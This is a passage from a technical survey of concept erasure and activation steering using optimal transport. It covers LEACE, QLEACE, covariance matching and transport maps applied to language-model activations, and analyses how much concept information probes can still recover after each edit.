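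Wasserstein distances give a different guarantee. Let $W_1$ be the smallest mean distance (unsquared) that points must move to turn one class into the other. By the Kantorovich–Rubinstein theorem, $W_1$ is the largest difference between the class averages of any score that changes by at most 1 per unit of distance. A probe whose probability of predicting class 1 changes by at most $L$ per unit therefore has an accuracy of at most $\tfrac12+\tfrac12LW_1$. With the classes at 0.9 and 1.1, $W_1$ is 0.2, so a probe with $L=1$ cannot exceed 60%, but one with $L=5$ can reach 100%. Ordinary training sets no limit on $L$, and standardising the inputs before fitting a probe would widen the gap between these classes tenfold.

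Chzhen and Schreuder prefer the Wasserstein measure partly because multiplying all predictions by a constant changes it but not total variation. That sensitivity to scale is sensible for salaries, since larger gaps are worse, but it is a drawback for erasure because a probe can undo the scaling.

They do prove a weak link between the two kinds of measure for predictions with bounded densities. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov distance, which determines the accuracy of the best single threshold, is at most a multiple of $U^{1/4}$. For two equally common groups with densities of at most 1, this bound guarantees that no threshold exceeds 55% accuracy only if the remaining spread $U$ is about one ten-millionth or less.

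Adding noise ensures that a small Wasserstein distance gives a small total variation, but it also increases the edit cost. If the eraser adds Gaussian noise with standard deviation $s$ in every direction, the total variation is at most $W_1/(s\sqrt{2\pi})$. For the points at 0.9 and 1.1, guaranteeing that no classifier exceeds 55% accuracy needs $s$ of about 0.8. This brings the total cost to 1.45, which is more than the cost of complete erasure. The noise adds $s^2$ to the cost for each dimension, so the total is larger in higher dimensions.

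### Geometric and random repair

*Obtaining fairness using optimal transport theory* compares the two partial edits under the names geometric repair, where every input moves part of the way, and random repair, where some inputs move all the way. In its example against geometric repair, one class is spread evenly between $K$ and $K+1$ and the other between $-K-1$ and $-K$. The classes do not overlap until they have moved a fraction $2K/(2K+1)$ of the way. For $K=10$, a probe can separate the classes perfectly until they have moved 95% of the way, when the eraser has used 91% of $V$.

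For random repair with probability $\lambda$, the paper shows that the total variation is at most $1-\lambda$. The exact value is $(1-\lambda)$ times the original total variation, because the repaired inputs have the same distribution in both classes and cancel out. The edit cost is $\lambda V$, so leakage falls linearly as the edit cost rises.

An eraser can sometimes use the budget better by merging the closest pairs of the optimal coupling first, and leaving the distant ones alone, than by choosing inputs at random. In the worked example with two Gaussians, merging the closest 90% of pairs has a transport cost of 1.22 and limits every probe to 55% accuracy. Random repair has a cost of 1.65 for the same limit. Both methods leave some inputs more exposed than others. In the example with two points, 55% accuracy means that the concept is completely hidden for nine tenths of the inputs and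 completely exposed for the rest.

The paper also uses the edit cost to bound the loss of accuracy on another task, but the theorem in its 2018 preprint is false as stated. Suppose the features have the same distribution in both groups and the outcome is the group itself. Then no edit is necessary and $V=0$, so the theorem implies no loss. But a classifier that sees only the features has to guess the outcome, while one that knows the group is always right. The proof in effect assumes that the classifier still has the group label. Adding this assumption to the theorem makes it a useful guarantee. If the probability of a positive outcome changes by at most $K$ per unit of distance within each group, the best classifier for the original data, left unchanged and given the group label, loses at most $2K\sqrt V$ in accuracy on the edited data.

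The experiment uses the Adult Income dataset, with records of 29,825 people. The researchers trained a logistic regression and a random forest to predict whether a person earns more than $50,000, using five numerical attributes such as age and weekly work hours. They then repaired only the 2,500 test records with respect to gender and ran the classifiers on them without retraining them. They measured fairness by disparate impact, here the rate of positive predictions for women divided by the rate for men. Before the repair, this ratio was about 0.5 for both classifiers.

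Complete repair raised the ratio to 1 when the eraser split each person's mass among several destinations. The error rose from 20.6% to 20.8% for the logistic regression and from 16.8% to 20.5% for the random forest. When the eraser instead sent each person to the average of those destinations, the ratios missed parity, at 0.94 and 1.10, and the errors rose further, to 21.8% and 22.7%.

The target for partial repair was a ratio of 0.8, a common legal benchmark. The last column of the table shows the results of the cost formulas above.

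| Classifier | Repair | Amount needed | Error | Theoretical edit cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | Random | 0.30 | 20.7% | $0.30V$ |
| Logistic regression | Geometric | 0.55 | 21.4% | $0.30V$ |
| Random forest | Random | 0.50 | 19.3% | $0.50V$ |
| Random forest | Geometric | 0.50 | 20.8% | $0.25V$ |

Random repair gave the lower error in both cases. The two methods had the same edit cost with the logistic regression, but random repair had twice the edit cost of the other method with the random forest, so edit cost did not predict the loss of accuracy. At higher amounts of repair, geometric repair brought the random forest closer to parity than random repair did. The researchers did not train a probe to recover gender, so their results show how two fixed classifiers respond to the edits, but not how much gender information a new probe could still recover.

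## Matching means and covariances in closed form

Computing the barycenter exactly requires the full class-conditional distributions, which nobody has for activations with thousands of entries. Means and covariances are much easier to estimate, and if an eraser only has to make them equal across classes, linear algebra gives the smallest edit. *LEACE* solves this problem for means. QLEACE, the quadratic eraser that Quirke and Belrose derived, solves it for means and covariances together.

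### Removing the difference between means

Equal class means defeat linear probes trained on a convex loss. To see why nothing weaker will do, take two classes labelled 0 and 1 and start a logistic probe at the best constant prediction, $p_1$. The gradient of its average loss with respect to the weights is

$$\mathbb{E}\bigl[(p_1-Z)X\bigr]=-\operatorname{Cov}(X,Z)=-p_0p_1\,\delta ,$$

where $\delta$ is the difference between the class means. Unless $\delta$ is zero, a small change in the weights lowers the loss, so the probe learns something about the concept.

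An affine eraser $r(x)=Px+b$ changes the covariance with the label from $\operatorname{Cov}(X,Z)$ to $P\operatorname{Cov}(X,Z)$, so it defeats linear probes exactly when $P\delta=0$. This condition leaves open how $P$ acts on other directions. *LEACE* uses that freedom to minimise the edit cost, while SPLINCE, a later method described in *Erasing the Wrong Thing*, uses it to preserve the covariance between the activations and another task's label.

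The optimal affine eraser has three steps. It whitens the activations, so that every direction has variance 1, and finds the component that correlates with the label. It then undoes the whitening and subtracts the result from the original activation. For two classes, this simplifies to

$$r(x)=x-\frac{\delta^\top\Sigma^{-1}(x-\mu)}{\delta^\top\Sigma^{-1}\delta}\;\delta ,$$

where $\mu$ and $\Sigma$ are the mean and covariance of the pooled activations. Apart from scale and an offset, the fraction is a linear regression's prediction of the label. LEACE in effect guesses the label from the activation and shifts the activation along $\delta$ accordingly. If the activations are already standardised, the formula just removes the component along $\delta$, which *MidSteer* (2026) identifies with a common way of steering a model away from a concept.

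The labelled variant uses the true label instead of a guess, and moves every class mean to the overall mean. EleutherAI derives it as the residual from a regression that predicts the activation from the label, the reverse of what a probe does. The table adds the cost of LEACE itself to the two costs of equalising the means given earlier:

| What the eraser uses | Least edit cost |
|---|---|
| The true label | $p_0p_1\lVert\delta\rVert^2$ |
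| Any function of the activation | $p_0p_1\lVert\delta\rVert^2/\lambda$ |
| An affine function of the activation | $p_0p_1\lVert\delta\rVert^2/R^2$ |

Here $\lambda$ is still the share of the label's variance that the activation explains, and $R^2$ is the share that a linear regression on the activation explains, so $R^2 \le \lambda$.

Earlier linear erasers used orthogonal projections because these move each point to the nearest point in the chosen subspace. *LEACE* gives an example in which they move points farther than necessary. Let $X_1$ and the concept $Z$ be independent and equally likely to be −1 or 1, and let $X_2=X_1+Z$. To remove the concept, an orthogonal projection must set $X_2$ to zero, which moves points by a mean squared distance of 2. LEACE sets $X_2$ equal to $X_1$, which removes the concept just as thoroughly with a mean squared distance of 1. It can do this because $X_1$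 predicts part of $X_2$ and is independent of the concept.

This greater precision does not correct errors in the estimated means. *Detecting a Shift Is Not Enough* (2026) shows that, for two classes, LEACE and two orthogonal methods all send only the direction of the estimated mean difference to zero. On new data, they all fail to remove the same part of the true difference.

### Why the metric does not matter for means

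LEACE minimises the size of the edit for every inner product at once, including those that give plain and whitened distance. In a suitable basis, any such measure of size is a weighted sum of the squared changes in each coordinate. The constraint also separates by coordinate, because each output coordinate must be uncorrelated with the label. The minimisation therefore splits into one problem per coordinate, and multiplying a problem's objective by a positive weight does not change its solution. The same argument covers the labelled variant.

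Matching covariances breaks this separation, since the off-diagonal entries of a covariance matrix tie the coordinates to one another.

### What linear erasure does to a model

*LEACE* tests the method on short biographies embedded by BERT, an early language model. Removing gender from the embeddings lowered a logistic regression's accuracy at predicting profession from 79.3% to 77.3%. The gap between women and men in how often the classifier recognised their profession fell from 0.198 to 0.084. Refitting the classifier on the edited embeddings raised accuracy to 78.1% but widened the gap to 0.158. LEACE equalises the overall means for women and men but not their means within each profession, so a linear classifier can still treat women and men in the same profession differently.

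In a second experiment, called "concept scrubbing", the researchers erase part of speech at every layer of a language model. They fit each eraser on activations that the erasers at earlier layers have already changed. They compare LEACE with SAL, an orthogonal method that ignores correlations between features, and with the removal of random directions. The table gives the loss in bits per byte of text.

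| Model | No edit | Random directions | LEACE | SAL | Word-frequency baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 7B | 0.69 | 0.69 | 1.73 | 3.24 | 2.90 |
| LLaMA 30B | 0.62 | 0.62 | 1.96 | 3.16 | 2.90 |
| Pythia 12B | 0.62 | 0.63 | 3.20 | 4.69 | 2.66 |

LEACE and SAL remove the same linear information, so the difference in their effects on the models is mostly unintended damage from SAL's larger edits. Someone who used only SAL would overestimate how much the models depend on part of speech. LEACE probably causes some unintended damage too, because it makes Pythia 12B perform worse than a baseline that uses only token frequencies, and losing part of speech alone should not do that.

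LEACE also made some models' activations grow until the computation failed, because its projection can lengthen vectors. The researchers blend it with SAL's projection just enough to stop the total variance from growing. The blend still prevents linear probes from recovering the concept, because both projections send the same directions to zero.

### Polynomial probes

A probe that is quadratic in the activation can use differences between classes in variances and correlations as well as means. Quirke and Belrose extend the result for linear probes to polynomials of any degree $N$. If every product of up to $N$ coordinates has the same average in every class, no polynomial probe of degree $N$ can improve on a constant prediction under any convex loss. Conversely, if no such probe beats a constant prediction under cross-entropy loss, each of these averages is the same in every class.

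The proofs for linear probes also work for polynomial probes if we replace means with moments (averages of products of coordinates), because a polynomial's average score within a class is a weighted sum of that class's moments.

For $N=2$, the eraser must equalise means and covariances. The theorem does not specify the common mean and covariance, so QLEACE uses the pair that requires moving the data least.

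### The distance between Gaussians

Suppose two distributions $P$ and $Q$ have means $m_P$ and $m_Q$ and covariances $\Sigma_P$ and $\Sigma_Q$. Any coupling pairs points $x$ and $y$ with some cross-covariance $C$, and its cost is

$$\mathbb{E}\,\|x-y\|^2=\|m_P-m_Q\|^2+\operatorname{tr}\Sigma_P+\operatorname{tr}\Sigma_Q-2\operatorname{tr}C .$$

Only means and covariances appear in this formula. For every coupling of $P$ and $Q$, there is a coupling of two Gaussians with the same means, covariances and $C$, and therefore the same cost. So no two distributions with these moments can be closer than the Gaussians are. Álvarez-Esteban and colleagues give the resulting bound, which goes back to Gelbrich:

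$$W_2(P,Q)^2\ \ge\ \|m_P-m_Q\|^2+\operatorname{tr}\Bigl(\Sigma_P+\Sigma_Q-2\bigl(\Sigma_P^{1/2}\Sigma_Q\Sigma_P^{1/2}\bigr)^{1/2}\Bigr).$$

The right side is the exact squared distance between the two Gaussians. If $\Sigma_P$ is invertible, the two sides are equal exactly when the optimal affine map between the Gaussians also maps $P$ to $Q$.

### The target covariance and the class maps

QLEACE uses this bound twice. First, the bound implies that for any target mean and covariance, the affine map between the corresponding Gaussians gives each class those moments at the lowest possible transport cost, whatever the shape of the class. Second, it reduces the choice of target moments to minimising the weighted sum of Gaussian distances, which is the barycenter problem for Gaussians.

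The target mean is the overall mean $\bar m$. The target covariance $S$ is the only positive-definite solution of

$$S=\sum_i p_i\bigl(S^{1/2}\Sigma_iS^{1/2}\bigr)^{1/2}.$$

This equation means that the optimal maps from the target to the classes average to the identity. If they did not, applying their average to the target would bring it closer to the classes.

That idea also gives an algorithm, which starts from a positive-definite guess $S_0$ for the target covariance. Each step computes the matrix of the optimal map from the current target to each class, takes the weighted average $H_n$ of these matrices, and sets $S_{n+1}=H_nS_nH_n$. Álvarez-Esteban and colleagues prove that the sequence converges to the correct covariance if at least one class covariance is positive definite, and in their simulations it converges quickly even in high dimensions.

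When the class covariances share the same axes, the target's standard deviation along each axis is the average of the classes' standard deviations, and one iteration starting from the identity matrix finds the solution. When the axes differ, averaging the matrix square roots only approximates the solution. For example, take two equally common classes with mean zero, one with variances 9 and 1 along the coordinate axes and the other with the same covariance rotated by 45 degrees. Using the averaged square roots gives a transport cost of 0.889, compared with 0.877 for the true solution.

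Once $S$ is known, each class gets the map

$$T_i(x)=\bar m+\Sigma_i^{-1/2}\bigl(\Sigma_i^{1/2}S\,\Sigma_i^{1/2}\bigr)^{1/2}\Sigma_i^{-1/2}(x-m_i).$$

Only the maps are in closed form, because computing $S$ generally requires the iteration when there are more than two classes. The maps also require every class covariance to be invertible, so each class must have more examples than the activation has entries.

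### A worked example in two dimensions

Let two classes be equally common, with no correlation between the coordinates.

| | Class 0 | Class 1 | Target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | $(-1,0)$ | $(1,0)$ | $(0,0)$ |
| Standard deviations | 1 and 4 | 3 and 2 | 2 and 3 |
| First coordinate becomes | $2(x_1+1)$ | $\tfrac23(x_1-1)$ | |
| Second coordinate becomes | $\tfrac34x_2$ | $\tfrac32x_2$ | |

The edit cost splits into a part for the means and a part for the covariances:

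$$\underbrace{\tfrac14\cdot 2^2}_{\text{means}}+\underbrace{\tfrac14\bigl[(1-3)^2+(4-2)^2\bigr]}_{\text{covariances}}=1+2=3 .$$

The covariance part equals the drop in average within-class variance, from 15 to 13.

The labelled version of LEACE matches only the means, at a transport cost of 1, and leaves the covariances different. Ordinary LEACE has no access to the label, so it has to set the whole first coordinate to zero, at a transport cost of 6. This is twice the cost of QLEACE, and the second coordinate still has a variance of 16 in one class and 4 in the other.

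If the classes are Gaussian, QLEACE erases the concept completely, and equation (3) gives the minimum cost $V$ of complete erasure. For other distributions, equation (3) gives a lower bound on $V$, because complete erasure also makes the means and covariances equal. Computing this bound requires only the class means and covariances.

### What higher moments still reveal

The disk and the ring have the same mean, so LEACE leaves them unchanged. QLEACE equalizes their covariances by stretching the disk to a radius of about 1.91 and shrinking the ring to about 1.35. This edit has a transport cost of 0.418, or 91% of the cost of complete erasure, yet a probe can still identify the class every time by checking whether a point lies on the circle of radius 1.35.

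A cubic probe does no better here, because the symmetry of both shapes makes all third moments zero. A degree-four probe can use the fourth power of the distance from the centre, which averages about 4.5 for the disk and 3.4 for the ring.

Extending QLEACE to higher moments is difficult. An activation with 1,000 entries has about half a million distinct variances and covariances, but about 167 million distinct third moments. Affine maps cannot equalise the third moments in general, because once the mean and covariance are fixed, they can only rotate or reflect the whitened class. The Gaussian bound does not cover third moments either.

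*LEACE* conjectures that no tractable method can stop every nonlinear probe from recovering a concept without also destroying other information, unless one knows in detail how the data were generated. In the worst case, the activations could contain the concept in encrypted form, and an erasure method would have to remove it without being able to detect it.

### Learning from erased images

Quirke and Belrose tested QLEACE on images, not on a language model. They erased class information from the images and then trained networks from scratch to predict the class. They wanted to test the hypothesis that networks learn simple statistics, such as means and covariances, before more complicated ones. If so, removing the simple statistics should slow learning.

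The experiments used CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes; SVHN, a set of photographed house numbers; and CIFARNet. They measured description length, the area under the curve of a network's validation loss against the number of training images. A lower value means the network needs fewer images to learn the classes.

LEACE slowed learning in every architecture, and widening the networks beyond roughly 500 to 1,000 neurons did not help. The results for QLEACE depended on the architecture. The table shows results on CIFAR-10 after normalisation, which gives every pixel value a mean of zero and a variance of one. The multilayer perceptron (MLP) is the simplest network. LeNet and ConvNeXt are convolutional networks, and Swin is a transformer for images.

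| Network | No edit | LEACE | Label-free approximation | Gradient-based variant | QLEACE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MLP | 7.14 | 8.49 | 8.94 | 10.02 | 11.41 |
| LeNet | 5.62 | 6.59 | 6.83 | 8.71 | 8.68 |
| ConvNeXt | 5.09 | 5.20 | 4.92 | 5.37 | 1.67 |
| Swin | 8.18 | 9.00 | 8.67 | 9.29 | 9.08 |

For the MLP, QLEACE raised the description length more than three times as much as LEACE did, which suggests that MLPs rely heavily on covariances. For ConvNeXt, QLEACE instead made the classes far easier to learn than in the original images.

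### Backfiring

Quirke and Belrose call this backfiring. QLEACE applies a different affine map to each class, which leaves traces of the label in the higher moments. Each pixel value lies between 0 and 255, so the images lie in a box. Each class's map turns this box into a slanted box with a different shape, and a network that recognises the shape can infer the class.

The grey levels can also reveal the class, even when the means and covariances are equal. If one class's map stretches a pixel's values by 10% and another's shrinks them by 10%, consecutive whole-number values end up 1.1 apart in one class and 0.9 apart in the other, so the spacing shows which map the eraser applied.

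Networks took time to learn to use these clues. On CIFAR-10, ConvNeXt and Swin at first learned more slowly from QLEACE's images than from any others. After about 16 epochs (passes through the training data), their loss dropped sharply and ended below that of networks trained on unedited images. QLEACE can also backfire with simple networks, as it did on CIFARNet with every MLP that had two or three layers.

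An exact barycenter eraser would not backfire, because it matches the whole distribution and not just the mean and covariance. Backfiring also makes leakage harder to test, because a nonlinear probe trained on QLEACE's output may learn to recognise the class maps. A high probe score therefore does not show that the concept survived from the original activations.

### Variants and later work

The label-free approximation, ALF-QLEACE, applies the same map to every class. It first applies LEACE, then finds the direction in which some class's covariance differs most from the average class covariance. It removes that direction from all activations, recomputes the covariances, and repeats. This procedure cannot add label information, by the data-processing inequality, but some differences in covariance remain.

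In most cases, ALF-QLEACE slowed learning less than LEACE alone, even though it includes LEACE. On normalised CIFAR-10, ConvNeXt learned slightly faster from ALF-QLEACE's output than from the original images. Since the method cannot add information, it must have made the existing information easier to use. Quirke and Belrose suspected that removing directions with large variance acts like data augmentation or normalisation, but normalising the images first gave ambiguous results. Description length therefore measures how easily a network learns the classes rather than how much information about them remains.

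The gradient-based variant edits the images directly, using an optimiser to reduce the differences between class means and between class covariances while penalising squared distance from the original images. The edited images stay recognisable and within the normal range of pixel values. This variant slowed learning in all the architectures and never backfired. The evidence for this is only experimental, because each image's edit depends on its class, so the data-processing inequality gives no guarantee. The method also produces no map for editing new images.

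Quirke and Belrose conclude that quadratic erasers are unreliable and recommend caution, while they consider LEACE dependable.

Avitan and colleagues later tested CovMatch, a form of covariance matching that needs less computation, on activations from 13 language models for three concepts. CovMatch is applied after LEACE and removes the two directions in which the covariances of the two classes differ most. A small neural network trained as a probe beat the majority guess by an average of 18.6 percentage points after LEACE alone and 8.9 points after CovMatch was added. Adding CovMatch also reduced utility somewhat. The loss of accuracy on a control task stayed within one point in 38 of the 39 settings with LEACE alone, and in 30 with both steps.

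Results varied widely around the average, depending on the concept. After both steps, the probe could barely detect sycophancy, but it still beat the majority guess by 14.8 points for gender and 11.5 for response safety. Removing more than two directions did not reduce leakage further and began to harm the control tasks. This suggests that much of the remaining information lies beyond the covariances, but the evidence is not conclusive because 7,200 training examples give only a rough estimate of covariances in up to 5,376 dimensions. Avitan and colleagues stop at covariances because they consider higher moments too unstable to estimate from samples of this size.

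## Transport maps applied to language-model activations

Researchers usually fit transport maps to language-model activations to steer the model, for example away from toxic text, rather than to erase a concept. A steering map moves a source class of activations onto a target class, whereas an eraser moves both classes to a common distribution.

### How steering differs from erasure

Under the two-class formula, steering the source class all the way onto the target has twice the transport cost of the barycenter eraser when the classes are equally common, but only a slightly higher cost when the source class is rare.

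Whether a probe can still detect a concept after steering depends on which activations are mapped. If the map is exact and moves only the source class, both classes end up with the target's distribution, so steering erases the concept completely. But many steering methods apply the map to every activation, toxic or not. If that map is invertible, the best probe does exactly as well as before, because it can undo the map first. The simplest case is adding the same vector to every activation, which moves both classes but doesn't change the difference between them.

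The concept switch in *MidSteer*, which replaces a concept with its opposite, has the same property. It reverses the sign of the covariance between activation and label, whereas linear erasure sets that covariance to zero. The smallest affine edit that reverses the sign is twice LEACE's edit, so it has four times the edit cost. Applying the switch a second time restores the original activations, so the switch destroys no information.

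*Representation Surgery* (Singh, Ravfogel and colleagues, 2024) explains why one might still prefer steering. A model that can no longer distinguish toxic from non-toxic text may still produce toxic text, possibly more often than before. Preventing this requires moving the activations all the way into the non-toxic class rather than halfway between the two classes.

### Matching means and covariances

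Singh and colleagues start from one activation vector per text and derive two affine maps, both of which leave the target class unchanged. The first adds the difference between the class means to every source activation, which is the smallest affine edit that makes the means equal. The second also matches the covariances and is the same as the optimal transport map between two Gaussians. (The paper states that the constraints alone determine this second map. They do not, since one could also rotate the whitened class, but this map does make the smallest edit.)

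The true class is unknown at run time, so the method must predict it. In the gender bias experiments, a small neural network with 96.8% accuracy selects the activations to move. During text generation, the map is applied only to hidden states that are closer to the toxic mean than to the non-toxic mean.

The gender experiment uses short biographies of people in 28 professions. The researchers moved the men's embeddings onto the women's, then trained a logistic regression to predict profession. The table shows the typical gap between women and men in how often the classifier recognised their profession. The classifier's overall accuracy is in brackets.

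| Edit | BERT | GPT-2 | Llama 2 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.155 (79.9%) | 0.168 (67.6%) | 0.143 (78.6%) |
| LEACE | 0.137 (79.7%) | 0.093 (67.0%) | 0.133 (79.5%) |
| Means | 0.141 (79.7%) | 0.094 (67.0%) | 0.139 (79.7%) |
| Means and covariances | 0.093 (78.5%) | 0.070 (66.0%) | 0.085 (78.3%) |

LEACE and mean matching gave similar results, as expected, since both equalise only the means. Matching covariances helped further even though the classifier is linear, probably because a linear score can have the same average for women and men but a wider spread in one group. Different proportions of each group then cross the classifier's threshold.

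To measure toxicity, the researchers sampled 25 short continuations from GPT-2 large for each of 10,000 non-toxic prompts. The toxicity column shows the score of each prompt's most toxic continuation, averaged over prompts. Perplexity measures how badly the model predicts Wikipedia text.

| Matched | Hidden states moved | Toxicity | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | None | 0.39 | 22.6 |
| Means | Those closer to the toxic mean | 0.33 | 22.7 |
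| Means and covariances | Those closer to the toxic mean | 0.29 | 24.2 |
| Means | All | 0.28 | 23.7 |
| Means and covariances | All | 0.17 | 54.0 |

The last edit reduced toxicity the most but also did by far the most damage to ordinary prediction. Because it applies an invertible map to every hidden state, it removed no information about toxicity. An edit can therefore greatly change a model's behaviour while leaving the concept fully readable from its hidden states.

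### Matching one unit at a time

Estimating a full covariance matrix takes many examples. Rodríguez, Blaas and colleagues (2024), in *Controlling Language and Diffusion Models by Transporting Activations*, avoid this by fitting a separate one-dimensional map for each unit, meaning each entry of the activation vector. Their method, Activation Transport, typically needs a few hundred sentences from each class and averages each unit's values over the tokens of a sentence. For each unit, it sorts the source values and the target values and fits a line through the matched pairs by least squares:

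$$T(a)=m_b+\omega\,(a-m_a),\qquad \omega=\rho\,\frac{\sigma_b}{\sigma_a}.$$

Here $m_a$ and $\sigma_a$ are the mean and standard deviation of the source values, $m_b$ and $\sigma_b$ are those of the target values, and $\rho$ is the correlation between the two sorted lists. If the distributions have the same shape, $\rho$ is 1 and the map matches the spread exactly. Otherwise the edited unit's values are slightly less spread out than the target values. The researchers call this map Linear-AcT. With $\omega=1$ it only shifts the mean, and they call that version Mean-AcT.

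Editing one layer changes the input to the next, so the researchers fit the maps one layer at a time, running the model with the earlier maps in place. At run time, each unit's activation moves a fraction $\lambda$ of the way to its mapped value at every token. When used to remove a concept, the maps by default change only values within the range seen in the source sentences.

On 1,000 prompts known to elicit toxic text, Linear-AcT reduced the share of toxic continuations from 4.17% to 0.56% for Gemma2-2B and from 5.80% to 1.35% for Llama3-8B. Mean-AcT reduced it to 0.54% and 1.38%, so matching the spread made no clear difference. With the image generator Stable Diffusion XL, Linear-AcT raised the share of images in a chosen style from about 12% to 95%, and the images kept about 80% of their similarity to the original prompt.

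Matching each unit's distribution across classes can still leave the joint distributions different. Suppose two units are jointly Gaussian in each of two equally common classes, and each unit has mean 0 and variance 1 in both classes. The correlation between the units is 0.8 in class 0 and −0.8 in class 1. Each unit has the same distribution in both classes, so the fitted maps leave the activations unchanged. But the units usually have the same sign in class 0 and opposite signs in class 1, so a probe that predicts the class from whether the signs match is right 79.5% of the time.

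| Edit | Edit cost | Best probe's accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Unit by unit | 0 | 79.5% |
| Joint map of class 0 onto class 1 | 0.8 | 50% |
| Joint maps of both classes to the barycenter | 0.4 | 50% |

In the barycenter, the units are uncorrelated and have variance 0.8. No unit-by-unit affine map with nonzero scaling factors can produce this result from either class, because scaling and shifting units separately doesn't change the strength of their correlation. Rodríguez and colleagues name joint distributions as a subject for future work.

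A follow-up, LinEAS, keeps the unit-by-unit maps but trains them jointly across all layers. Rodríguez, Klein and colleagues (2025), in *End-to-end Learning of Sparse Interventions on Activations to Steer Generation*, minimise the sum of the squared one-dimensional Wasserstein distances over all units and layers, using only 32 toxic and 32 non-toxic sentences. On a harder set of prompts, LinEAS reduced Gemma2-2B's toxic continuations from 13.4% to 4.0%, compared with 7.8% for Linear-AcT fitted on the same sentences. On DeepSeek-7B, Linear-AcT did slightly better, with 11.1% against 12.1% for LinEAS. In a separate comparison of edited images, ten participants preferred LinEAS's 63% of the time, Linear-AcT's 24% and a third method's 12%.

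This training objective also fails on the two-unit example, because the sum of one-dimensional distances at that layer is already zero before any edit. A result on Qwen-7B also makes it unlikely that LinEAS erases toxicity. Penalizing the number of edited units cut their share to about 1% without weakening the effect on toxicity. At the first edited layer, a probe can still read all the other units exactly as before.

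*Dynamically Scaled Activation Steering* (2025) adds a logistic regression at each layer to set the strength of the edit for each input. Training it only to match the target distribution gave strengths close to 1 for every input, because that objective did not penalise edits to activations already in the target class. The method therefore adds a penalty for such edits. This brings it closer to moving only the source class, but the regression has to detect the concept in the activation to set the strength.

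### Matching clusters

A single affine map treats each class as one cloud of points, but toxic text includes insults, threats and obscenity, which may form separate clusters. *Concept Heterogeneity-aware Representation Steering* (Abdullaev, Wong and colleagues, 2026) models each class as a mixture of Gaussians. Its method, CHaRS, clusters each class's activations with k-means, then solves a transport problem between the source centres $a_i$ and the target centres $b_j$, with an added entropy term that spreads the mass more widely. The result is a table $P$ whose entry $P_{ij}$ is the mass sent from source cluster $i$ to target cluster $j$.

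The method assumes that all clusters have the same round shape, so moving one cluster onto another only takes a shift of $b_j-a_i$. At run time, an activation $x$ receives a weighted average of these shifts:

$$x'=x+\alpha\sum_{i,j}\frac{P_{ij}\,k(x,a_i)}{\sum_{r,s}P_{rs}\,k(x,a_r)}\,(b_j-a_i).$$

The weight $k(x,a_i)$ falls with the distance between $x$ and $a_i$, and $\alpha$ sets the strength. Because of the averaging, the source class may not land on the target distribution. If half of a cluster's mass should go to one target cluster and half to another, the whole cluster lands between them, where the target class may have no activations.

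The table shows the percentage of toxic continuations, with perplexity on Wikipedia in brackets.

| Model | Unsteered | Linear-AcT | CHaRS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma2-2B | 2.93 (14.40) | 0.67 (14.62) | 0.53 (15.06) |
| Llama3-8B | 4.80 (9.17) | 1.93 (9.32) | 1.23 (9.85) |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 3.43 (10.13) | 1.80 (10.36) | 1.03 (10.61) |

Abdullaev and colleagues write that CHaRS does not degrade general ability relative to Linear-AcT, but perplexity is a little higher with CHaRS for all three models. With the image generator FLUX.1, CHaRS induced a "cyberpunk" style at a lower strength than Linear-AcT and kept the images closer to the original prompt.

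These comparisons omit the simplest baseline, adding the difference between the class means to every activation. Makarov (2026), in *One Vector or Many?*, proves that the average of the cluster shifts, weighted by source cluster size, equals that difference whatever the transport plan, because the shifts start on average at the source mean and end on average at the target mean. A clustered map can therefore differ from a mean shift only by treating activations in different regions differently.

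Makarov tested CHaRS with its default settings on Gemma-2-2B and Granite-3.1-2B at two strengths. In all eight tests, it was statistically equivalent to Mean-AcT, within 10% on toxicity and 2% on perplexity. At strength 3, a sharper version with 32 clusters, fitted on individual tokens, left 37–39% less toxicity than the mean shift on Gemma and 51–61% less on Granite. A nearly constant map built from the same clusters also left 14–30% less, so it is unclear how much of the gain comes from treating tokens differently.

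A strength of 3 is also far from transport. An edit of this strength, applied only to the source class, would move the source mean past the target mean and leave the two about twice as far apart as before.

*Conditional Optimal Bridge for Riemannian Activation Steering* (Dalili, Narayanan and colleagues, 2026) also works with the whole activation vector. It uses a Schrödinger bridge, a randomised counterpart of optimal transport, between points on a sphere. Across four models, this method outperformed earlier steering methods in nearly all tests of helpfulness, truthfulness and detoxification.

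### Whether the concept stays readable

The toxicity and image tests measure only the model's output, which is weak evidence about what a probe could read from its activations. *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (2026) compares a family of directions in activation space and finds that the best direction for probing a concept is not the best one for steering it. This held in 59 of 60 combinations in a sweep over layers for truthfulness and sentiment. An edit chosen for its effect on behaviour may therefore leave much of the readable information in place.

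The bias experiments in *Representation Surgery* come closer to measuring leakage. Singh and colleagues prove that once means and covariances match, two activations are on average equally far apart whether they come from the same class or from different classes. This doesn't rule out leakage, because it is also true of the disk and the ring after QLEACE, where a probe identifies the class every time. They also looked at the 128 nearest neighbours of each of 1,000 biographies. After the edit, about 52% of the neighbours had the same gender, close to the 50% expected by chance. This works as a crude nonlinear probe, but averaging over so many neighbours can hide finer structure, and the paper reports no trained nonlinear probe on the edited activations.

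Their dialect experiment allows a stricter check. It uses tweets in African-American and Standard American English, with equal numbers in each dialect and equal numbers of positive and negative tweets. In the most skewed version, 95% of the African-American English tweets are positive and 95% of the Standard American English tweets are negative. By the earlier argument about nurses and doctors, a sentiment classifier whose predictions are independent of dialect can be at most 55% accurate on these tweets.

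After either of the two maps, the classifier's accuracy was 64.7%, down from 90.7%. That accuracy is possible only if it predicted "positive" at least 19 percentage points more often for African-American English than for Standard American English. Guessing the dialect from the predicted sentiment would then be right at least 59.7% of the time. The gap in true positive rates fell from 0.193 to 0.086 with covariance matching and 0.069 with mean matching, and the paper concludes from this that steering removed the effect of the skew. But that gap compares only tweets with the same true sentiment, so it can be small even when the dialect can still be guessed from the predictions. Some of the leakage may come from tweets whose dialect the neural network guessed wrongly, but it appears even in the predictions of a linear classifier trained for a different task.

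## Estimating the transport from samples and the limits of entropic regularisation

The steering methods use restricted maps (affine, unit by unit, or averaged over clusters) because researchers have only a sample of activations from each class. The barycenter eraser requires optimal maps between the full distributions, and without further assumptions, the data needed to estimate these maps grows exponentially with the dimension of the activations.

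### How slowly a sample approaches its distribution

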